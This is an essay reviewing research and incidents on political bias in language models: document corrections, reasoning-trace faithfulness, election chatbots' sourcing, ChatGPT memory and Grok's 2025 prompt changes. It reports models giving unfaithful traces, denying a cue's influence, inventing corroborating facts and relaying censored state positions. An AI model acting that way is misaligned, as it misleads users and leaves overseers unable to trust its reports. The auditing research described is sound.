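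This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a Chinese model to read uncensored material, but it is weak evidence that context can override a model's bias. A summary only reports what an article says, so R1 could accurately summarise an account of the 1989 killings without changing how it would answer questions about them. Naseh and colleagues think that direct questions, rather than tasks, trigger the censorship. Alali and colleagues found that very short arguments did little to change DeepSeek's support for the Chinese government.

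Some hosting services reject certain documents before they reach the model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) put large batches of randomly chosen Wikipedia introductions into the context of models hosted by Chinese companies. Three of the 1,024 introductions caused Moonshot's service to reject the whole batch. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual whom the party purged in the 1950s, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist. Z.ai's service also rejected batches that contained the text on Cheng. Such a filter could also block a good correction fetched by a retrieval system, and the system's designer might attribute the failure to the model. Running the weights on one's own computer avoids this filter but leaves any trained-in censorship in place.

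A proper test would run a model locally and use two groups of facts: those the model sometimes states without help, which training must have suppressed, and those it never states under any method, which it may lack. Researchers would ask the same direct question with no document, with an unrelated document of equal length, and with an article that contains the facts. If the unrelated document drew out the suppressed facts as well as the article did, the article's contents would have contributed nothing to that result. Researchers would then ask a related question that doesn't mention the article, and challenge the answer. The question sets of Casademunt and colleagues and the articles that R1 summarised already provide the materials for most of this.

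## What reasoning traces show when evidence and training conflict

A reasoning trace can help explain why a document failed to correct a model's biased answer only if the trace is faithful to what determined that answer. A fluent trace can easily be unfaithful, because the model produces it by the same next-word prediction as any other text.

A trace can also change the answer, because it becomes part of the context for everything the model writes next, even though much of it came from the weights. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), which did not study politics, found that reasoning helps models answer factual questions mostly by helping them recall what the weights already store, and that traces often bring up related facts. A model that reasons about a state narrative may therefore recall facts that undermine it or more of the narrative itself.

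Early tests of faithfulness planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether the trace mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that traces often left it out. In 2026, Yüksel and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models and found that they acknowledged such hints 87.5% of the time in their internal thinking but only 28.6% of the time in the text meant for users. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites both results but argues that a conflict with training is a harder test, because the model would have to report how firmly it holds its trained answer, rather than just whether a hint was present.

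### The same reasoning for opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata used 200 PopQA questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, and paired each question with a false document. He tested eight models, counting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice because each ran once with thinking on and once with it off. Each model had to reason step by step, rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answer.

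The main comparison covers the obscure questions in two versions from his earlier study. One version had the model's own answer already in the conversation, and the other included an instruction to use its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model gave the document's answer in one version and the correct answer in the other.

Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that credit a source, such as "the document says", from the reasoning in these pairs, then scored how similar the two texts in each pair were, with 1 for identical meaning. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, which is 96% of the 0.817 average for pairs with the same answer.

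One question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the false document identified him as a politician. In both versions, Claude wrote that Seki is a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and teaches guitar. In the first version, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, and partly accepted the document. In the second, it objected that the claim did not fit what it knew, and rejected the document. It gave its confidence as 4 both times.

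This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. The two versions gave different instructions about which source to trust, but the facts about Seki stayed the same. Faithful traces could therefore contain the same facts in both versions and differ only in the instruction applied. That difference would probably appear in phrases such as "based on my knowledge", which the analysis deleted. The similarity score also depends heavily on subject matter, so two paragraphs about Seki would score high even if they supported opposite conclusions. The result does show that most of a trace can be useless for predicting the answer, because it consists of facts the model would include under either instruction.

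GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. It cited specific facts, such as a birthplace in Norway, when the user mentioned the document, and wrote that it had no specific knowledge when told to rely on its own knowledge. But each model contributed only 3 to 13 of the 71 pairs, too few to conclude that the other models' reasoning stayed the same. In the models that expose their internal thinking, that thinking differed more between opposite answers than the visible explanation did, mostly because of Gemini.

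The confidence ratings carried a weak signal. On obscure questions, a model was more likely to follow the document when its confidence was lower. Confidence was also slightly higher when the model had known the answer beforehand, but that relationship explains only about 2% of the variation. Jeripity Venkata advises people who monitor models to look at the confidence ratings rather than the arguments. With a signal this weak, this may help someone comparing thousands of answers, but it is of little use for judging a single answer.

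Some traces also contained invented support for the document. When a false document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. When Llama followed a document, an automatic detector flagged 15.2% of its answers for claiming independent knowledge, although about 40% of the flags were false alarms. A user who pastes in a partisan claim could easily mistake invented support like this for confirmation from a second source.

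### Recognising a reason without using it

A model has a good reason to prefer a document over its training when the fact in question has changed since it was trained. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tests whether models take this into account. Its dataset contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as Juan Soto's baseball team, and a similar number that don't change, such as his birthplace. Nearly all the models had training data that ended before 2025. Each question came with a short paragraph, and the prompt told the model to evaluate the paragraph critically before deciding whether to rely on it.

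A model that used this reason well would accept a true paragraph about Soto's new team and reject a false one about his birthplace, but the models mostly accepted both. Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer for 80.5% of the changed facts after reading a true paragraph, and the false answer for 87.2% of the stable facts after reading a false one. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, did so for 63.7% and 57.8%, respectively.

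Wallat and colleagues then had another model check 1,000 traces of each kind for the steps that a good decision would need.

| Share of traces that | Qwen3-8B, stable fact, false paragraph | Qwen3-8B, changed fact, true paragraph | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false paragraph | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact, true paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noted a conflict with memory | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
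| Noted whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Used this to accept or reject the paragraph | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

In 79% of its traces about stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B considered whether the fact could change, but it used this to judge the paragraph in only 3.5%. A model can evidently raise the right consideration in a trace without acting on it.

The researchers also gave the models the current date and asked them to pay special attention to whether the answer changes over time. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces that used this reasoning on changed facts rose from 20% to 61%, under a stricter count that included only traces that also acknowledged the conflict. Its correct answers rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained 20 points, while the other four models changed by −4 to +7 points. On stable facts, the models accepted false paragraphs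 about as often as before. The paper describes the improvements as small and inconsistent, which is fair for the other four models but understates the two GPT-OSS results.

Better reasoning of this kind would help a model accept some political corrections, such as news that a government has fallen or a law has changed, but it would hinder others. The number of people who died at a protest decades ago is a stable fact, so a model that rejected every document contradicting its memory of stable facts would also reject hospital records that correct a false official figure.

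### When the reasoning comes before the evidence

A system that searches in several rounds may write a conclusion before it finds the decisive document. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested whether models then follow the document or their earlier reasoning. For each question, they made two versions of the evidence, such as one with Jimmy Fallon's real birthplace and one with a false birthplace. They had a model write a reasoning trace from one version, then swapped in the other and asked for a short answer.

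The experiment had two arrangements. In continuation, the old trace appeared in the model's own thinking, after the new evidence, and the model continued directly to its answer. In a separate call, the model received the same trace as user text, followed by the evidence. The table shows how often the answer followed the current evidence on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining information from several passages.

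| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

A common test of faithfulness is to delete the reasoning trace and see whether the answers get worse. Deleting it reduced accuracy by about as much in both arrangements, so the test can't show which source the model follows when the sources disagree.

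In two of the Qwen models, the last line alone was nearly as useful as the whole trace. This fits the Seki example, in which Claude recited the same facts twice and only the conclusion differed. The last line may affect the answer more than any other part of the trace, but it explains little because it usually states the answer.

Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning trace against the evidence didn't help. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of the HotpotQA conflicts with this instruction and 14.1% without it. When told to reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace labelled as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6%. Asking a model to start its reasoning over is therefore probably a better way to correct a slanted answer than asking it to check what it wrote.

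These experiments test evidence against an old trace rather than against training, so they bear on political bias only indirectly. A biased model might write its usual conclusion in its first round of reasoning, and a later document would then have to outweigh both that conclusion and the weights. The models did follow an old trace more often when it contained the real answer, which suggests that training and an old trace can reinforce each other. But the continuation figures are probably too pessimistic for search systems, because new results normally arrive after the earlier reasoning. For Gemma and Qwen, the order of trace and evidence accounted for 60% to 91% of the gap between the two arrangements.

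### Denying an influence

Unlike these factual questions, moral choices often have no agreed answer. In the main test in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers added a short cue favouring one group, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save the old, then tried a matching cue for the other. They repeated the experiment with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the rescue test and 17.7 on BBQ. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% in the rescue test and 10.5% on BBQ went against the cue.

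The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence their choice and whether it had worked. In 78% of trials with cues that had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue and denied that it had any effect.

That figure comes from answers to a follow-up question, with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't measure the faithfulness of reasoning traces. It also reflects GPT-5.2 almost entirely, since 5,100 of the 5,200 trials used that model. The other 100 used DeepSeek, whose answers acknowledged the influence in 92 trials.

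Many of GPT-5.2's denials could be true. When the user wanted to save old people, GPT-5.2 chose them 26% of the time, compared with 42% without the cue. That shift requires only 16 of every 100 choices to have changed, so the model could be right to deny the influence in the other 84. Still, on BBQ it denied the effect in 75% of trials when the cue had backfired, compared with 21% when the cue had worked. Its self-reports seem least reliable when it overcorrects, and a model might also overcorrect when someone pushes it away from a political lean.

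Blandfort and colleagues examined traces separately, in the rescue test with reasoning switched on. When the model stated in its trace that it would follow the cue, the effect on its choices tended to be large. When it rejected the cue, the median effect was zero. But some cues had strong effects even though the model never mentioned them in its traces, so the traces were informative on average but unreliable in individual cases.

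Reasoning also changed which cues worked. In the rescue test, it reduced the effect of appeals to the user's wishes, emotional appeals and role-play by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of three biased worked examples. The traces suggest why. Given examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern in its trace and then looked for a hypothesis under which right-handed people would be worth more. Bianchi and colleagues also found that worked examples shifted most models' political answers more than assigned roles did. A reasoning model may therefore not adopt a user's stated politics but still pick up a slant from a few examples, because it treats the examples as evidence about the task.

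### The traces of a censored model

DeepSeek-R1 shows its full reasoning trace, so researchers can compare the trace with the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this for 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored, asking R1 in Mandarin to comment on each. On 72 topics, the trace contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. This was most common on law enforcement, politics and history, and it didn't happen on any of 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires. Naseh and colleagues had found that R1 skipped its trace when it censored an answer, but they had selected questions that drew a refusal or a standard statement.

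The keyword test shows that R1 changed the subject, but it's weak evidence that R1 withheld information it had. A trace often begins by restating the question, so it can contain the keywords even if the rest is a plan to evade the question.

The researchers also gave each trace to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, including "government", "transparency" and "fact". But the missing words also included "comment", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which V3 might well use if it treated the trace as a piece of writing to review. Naseh and colleagues found that V3 also censors some political answers, so it is a doubtful standard for judging R1's.

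Counting facts would be more convincing than counting words. If a trace correctly states that police detained the organisers of a protest but the answer leaves this out, ignorance can't explain the omission. This inference holds even if the trace is unfaithful, because it concerns what the model can state, not why it answered as it did.

R1's traces can also contain the official position. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in English and Traditional Chinese, and R1 failed all ten in both languages. One of its traces included the claim that "Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times", and another included the statement that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle".

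Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. An answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty, so the scoring favors one side of the dispute and a carefully neutral answer could fail. The quotations are still good evidence that R1 can use its reasoning to argue for a trained position instead of examining it.

Ko suggests that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship, since DeepSeek's ordinary chat model passed five of the ten questions in Chinese. But the chat model passed only one in English, and it differs from the reasoning model in other ways besides reasoning. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

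The first quotation asserts the claim as fact, while the second treats it as a position the model has to convey. The second would fit Casademunt and colleagues' finding that censored models can often identify the falsehoods in their own answers. But training could have taught R1 to write either sentence, so the wording of a trace can't establish whether the model represents the official account as true.

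### Does more reasoning weaken a trained lean?

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether reasoning reduces six biases known from psychology, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In four model families, the models that reasoned were no less biased than counterparts that didn't, and bias didn't reliably fall as a model wrote more.

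The test covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 reasoning tokens regardless of the limit the researcher set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest setting, so much longer reasoning might still help. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five test questions, though with so few questions this could be chance.

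*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which step-by-step reasoning made three small models more likely to choose an option because of its position in the list. It reversed a fourth model's position preference.

In Blandfort and colleagues' rescue test, reasoning did reduce a default preference. The models chose their preferred demographic group 67% of the time without reasoning and 55% with it. They also saved the larger group more often, 97% of the time instead of 82%. The models could apply a simple competing principle here, saving more lives, but few political questions have one that both sides accept.

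Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped little against implanted false beliefs. R1's reasoning traces on Taiwan go further and support the trained answer.

These results suggest that reasoning weakens a political lean when it leads the model to a fact or principle that counts against the lean, and the model then acts on it. If training has instead taught the model a set position on the subject, the model is more likely to use its reasoning to defend that position. Longer reasoning therefore does not reliably correct political bias. None of these studies tested the effect of reasoning length directly, which would require giving a politically biased model the same corrective document and varying only how long it reasons.

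### What an auditor can infer from a trace

If a reasoning trace mentions a retrieved document, the model has at least processed that document, and if it states a true fact that the answer omits, the model could have included that fact. Omissions from a trace are much weaker evidence, because cues can have strong effects without appearing in it.

Searching traces for openly biased sentences is not enough either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) applied automatic classifiers to more than 27,000 traces on questions involving gender and found that openly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. A political audit that looks only for partisan language would likewise probably miss selective answers.

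Actions recorded in a trace are easier to verify than motives. When xAI's Grok searched for Elon Musk's views before answering, its queries showed what it had done, whatever explanation it gave. An auditor can check such queries against the search log, but there is no similar record for a sentence such as "I will weigh both sides fairly". Auditors also need to know whether they have the full reasoning or a summary, which may omit parts of it. For GPT-5.2, Blandfort and colleagues refer to reasoning summaries.

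A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the context. In the rent-cap example, suppose the trace gives the official evaluation's finding that construction fell by a fifth as the reason for lowering the housing forecast. An auditor could request the forecast again without the evaluation, and then with a version in which construction fell by half. Each version should be tested in several new conversations because answers vary between runs. If the forecast stays the same, the evaluation did not determine it, despite the reason given in the trace.

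## Chatbots that search the web: audits and incidents

A chatbot with web search largely chooses what it reads, whereas researchers chose the documents in the experiments with fixed political texts. The chatbot's model writes search queries, opens some of the pages that the search tool returns, and writes an answer with links to the pages it cites. Ideological bias in the weights can therefore affect the answer both directly and through the evidence the model collects.

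### Where a lean can enter

Suppose a councillor asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rents. A model that associates rent caps with protecting tenants might search for "rent cap evictions" and find a page reporting that evictions fell in the neighbouring city. Another might search for "rent cap housing construction" and find a page reporting that construction fell. Both pages would be accurate, and neither query looks partisan on its own.

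The search tool can add bias because it covers only part of the web and ranks some pages above others. Some newspapers block the programs that AI companies use to read websites, while political parties usually want those programs to read their sites. The model then chooses which results to use, which facts to include, and which pages to cite. It may also skip the search and answer from its weights alone.

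Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded several of these stages. On each of the 18 days before the November 2026 American midterm elections, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, race and day.

The models' first queries already differed. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly looked up positions, while Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and over half of its citations went to news outlets. GPT used the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, while Claude most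 often used Yahoo, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the New York Times.

Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. They were all searching the same web, so the models or their search tools must account for most of the difference. These figures describe what kind of source each model used and don't show that any answer favoured a party. A voter who gets polls instead of policies learns less about what the candidates propose, but this may affect both candidates equally.

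### Voting advice in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) compared models with search on and off. In the last week before Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, they asked five inexpensive models to pick one of eleven parties for an invented voter. Each prompt, in Japanese, gave the voter's sex and region, stated whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside, and instructed the model to search the web. In 24 of the 25 versions, the prompt also gave the voter's opinion on the issue that mattered most to them, such as that Japan should keep the pacifist Article 9 of its constitution. There were 36,300 prompts in all.

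When the prompt contained no opinion, GPT-5 Mini recommended the Japanese Communist Party 7.3% of the time, and the other four models did so at most 1.6% of the time. Left-leaning opinions raised these rates sharply. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, raised them by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats, took the same one, so other parties would also have suited voters with these opinions.

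Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sites the models can access. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, whereas major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. In a separate test, the models sorted web addresses into news media and public relations. They nearly always classified national newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but they sometimes labelled party pages as news. *Akahata* is hard to classify because it has the masthead, articles and editorials of an ordinary newspaper.

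The study's data give reason to doubt that retrieval is the main cause. Party websites were the largest group of sources in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. For the version of Grok 4.1 Fast that searched only the web, national newspapers were the largest group in 48.0%. If party websites were driving the advice, the Communists' share should have risen more for GPT-5 Mini than for Grok. Averaged over the twelve left-leaning opinions, it rose by about 53 points for GPT-5 Mini and 60 for Grok.

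In March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall made a more direct comparison, giving four of the strongest models then available 100 voter profiles each, with search on and with search off.

| Rise in Communist recommendations after a left-leaning opinion | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

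The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to recommend a party in 96 of 100 cases without search, so its results with and without search can't be compared. In a repeat with the cheaper models, the pull without search was the same or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but substantially weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Retrieval probably explains part of the pull in those last two models.

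Current web pages neither created nor corrected the preference in the three models in the table. The party's openness could still be the ultimate cause, acting through the weights, if its pages were also plentiful in the training data. Miyazaki and Hall didn't examine training data. The samples in the table are also small, and the researchers collected them after the election, when a search could return the result.

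Another comparison tested Grok 4.1 Fast with web search alone and with web search plus posts on X, Musk's social network. Adding X changed each party's share by less than two points. The largest gain was 1.9 points for Reiwa, a radical-left party, and the Communists lost 1.0.

GPT-5 Mini also declined to recommend a party more often to voters with a right-leaning opinion (21.1%) than to those with a left-leaning one (16.4%). It declined to give a recommendation to 37.9% of voters who wanted to limit the number of foreign workers.

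### Partisan sites that look like local news

Even a politically neutral model can pass on a source's slant if it does not identify the source as partisan. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested this in September 2026 with sites that resemble local newspapers but belong to political networks, and its analysts published the results in Politico. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

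ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so these rates correspond to 17 and 7 answers. The gap between Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%) is two answers and could easily be due to chance.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the prompts involved six sites of each kind. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so even a search tool with no political preference would return more of their articles. The two percentages add up to exactly 48.2%, which implies that no answer cited sites from both sides. Because NewsGuard picked the twelve sites, 48.2% is probably too high an estimate for election questions in general.

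NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. NewsGuard (2026) announced that the browser extension it sells shows its reliability scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard also runs a news chatbot that uses only sites it rates as generally reliable, so it competes with the products it audits. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers, which makes its exact figures hard to verify.

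A later test by the American broadcaster NPR supports the general finding. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT cited such sites in answers about House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) counts 19 such answers, about half of those tested. One of the 19 responded to a question about which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

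A preference for detail is enough to explain that ranking, because a site devoted to one candidate will usually contain more about that candidate's plans than a newspaper that covers the whole race. A model that prefers detailed sources will therefore also favor whoever publishes the most. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Both companies' products had access to the same web, so the difference must come from their search tools, filters or models.

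NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an earlier test done with NewsGuard, did include a baseline, the first page of ordinary search results. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false narrative as true or didn't challenge a false premise in the question. A search engine failed if its relevant links offered only false information. For the most part, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, so those citations may reflect ordinary search results more than any bias in the weights.

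Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers with AI judges calibrated to experts, reported more alarming figures without such a baseline. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. ChatGPT did so in 51%. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mainly leaned right.

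Yet ChatGPT was also the most accurate of the four chatbots in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. About 9% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. These error rates cover all subjects and the 51% covers only foreign policy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a list of citations is a poor guide to what an answer asserts, because an answer may cite China's *Global Times* as evidence of what happened or only to report what the Chinese government claims.

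### The political lean of cited news

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed the largest set of citations among the audits here, 366,087 from 12 models. The citations came from answers to users' own questions, collected between March and May 2025 on a website where users compare two AI search systems. Only 9% of them went to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet from −1 to +1 according to whether registered Democrats or Republicans mostly shared it on Twitter, and counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

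| Share of news citations | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(The paper's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but each row adds up to about 100% only in this arrangement.)

Left-leaning outlets outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 19 to 1 for every company. But the political labels are rough. The New York Times and CNN count as centre, while Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning based on which Americans share them. Part of the left-leaning share therefore has little to do with American politics. Of the citations to outlets with a reliability rating, between 89.7% (Perplexity) and 96.2% (OpenAI) went to highly rated ones. A preference for highly rated outlets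 might also reduce the right's share if fewer right-leaning outlets are highly rated.

Yang found that the subject of a question had little effect on the share of left-leaning citations, and infers that the lean comes mainly from the AI systems, but could not determine which part of a system is responsible. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the lean nor the quality of the outlets predicted which answer people preferred, so users' preferences gave the companies little reason to change what their systems cite.

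The choice of baseline can change whether a model's sources appear to lean left or right. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics over a week in May 2025, and compared the outlets with those in Google News. GPT-4o Mini's outlets were to the right of Google's, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were slightly to the right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were modestly to the left. This is compatible with Yang's result, because earlier audits found that Google itself favours left-leaning outlets. A model can therefore be to the right of Google News and still cite far more outlets from the left than from the right.

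The models also used fewer outlets than Google News, which returned an average of 19.8 per topic. GPT-4o Mini averaged 11.1, Claude 13.1 and Gemini 15.2, though Gemini's average wasn't significantly lower than that of Google News.

### What the chatbot remembers about the user

Chatbots also take context from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature uses past chats to tailor answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. If those chats reveal the user's politics, even a neutral question about a candidate comes with political context.

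*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), measured how ChatGPT's memory affected its political answers in real accounts. In the four days up to the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. One question asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on.

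ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Because the researchers asked twice under each setting, they could subtract the usual difference between two answers without memory from the difference between an answer with memory and one without it. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

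These shifts are small, especially compared with those Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when they wrote the user's ideology into the prompt. Many people's chat histories probably contain only faint signs of their politics. An average could also hide large changes in the answers a few users received.

When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. The researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone, and attributed the shift to what the answers emphasised. Users would have trouble noticing this because they don't normally see the answers other people get.

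The results are preliminary, and switching memory off doesn't remove all personal context. The model often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and patterns of use, so the comparison may understate how much ChatGPT personalises its answers. The comparison also measures movement towards the user's party from the model's default answer. If the model leans left by default, that movement might look like a correction for a conservative user, but it would push answers further left for a liberal user.

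### Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok offers a rough natural experiment on the system prompt, because the company changed its instructions several times in 2025 and the effects were public. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* identifies Grok as the one noticeable exception among chatbots that otherwise changed little as politics in Washington shifted.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts. Grok followed the instruction more reliably in what it talked about than in what it concluded. The Guardian quoted replies in which Grok wrote that its creators had told it to accept the genocide as real, and that this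 conflicted with the evidence, including a South African court ruling. A model's account of its own instructions is normally weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that an instruction existed.

In early July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness. It later attributed the posts to an update that had been live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including ones not to fear offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

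If that account is right, a few lines of context made Grok give extremist answers, though the same weights had given ordinary ones days earlier. The effect was large, but xAI evidently didn't control which way it shifted the answers. Some of the content also came from users' posts, which Grok was instructed to match. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that context can introduce an extreme slant than that it can remove a moderate one.

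The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok's instructions and reported in September 2025 that the effect varied by subject. By 11 July, the changes to the instructions had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A general instruction to distrust the media evidently doesn't shift every political answer in the same direction.

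xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and its visible steps included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. He found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt.

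xAI's explanation was that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, the model then searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

Here the model's weights directly shaped its context. An association between Grok, xAI and Musk led the model to run a search, and the results entered the context as evidence. This effect would not have appeared in an experiment that gave Grok 4 a fixed set of documents. The new instruction could stop the search without removing the association, so the fix might fail when a question is worded differently.

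Grok is a poor experiment for two other reasons. The company replaced the model the day after the antisemitic posts, which makes later answers hard to compare with earlier ones. Users also shared the best-known examples because they were shocking, so these examples don't show how often Grok behaved this way.

### Telling the weights from the sources

An audit of a chatbot's finished answers can't show how much of their lean comes from the model and how much from its sources, even if the auditor scores the sources too. Leaving out the error term, the formula that Kim and colleagues used for retrieval adds the model's own bias to the bias of the documents multiplied by s, the model's sensitivity to them. Suppose an auditor scores a chatbot's cited pages at −0.4 and its answers at −0.5, with negative numbers for the left. These scores fit both a model with a strong lean of −0.4 that mostly ignores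 its sources (s = 0.25) and a model with a slight lean of −0.1 that follows them completely (s = 1). Balanced pages would leave the first model's answers at −0.4 but bring the second's to −0.1, so the auditor can't tell whether better retrieval would solve the problem.

Switching search off gives an estimate of the model's own bias, which is why the Japanese comparison is useful. But it can also change whether the model answers, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also doesn't explain the −0.4 for the cited pages. The web may contain more material from one side, the search tool may rank that material higher, or the model's queries may favor it.

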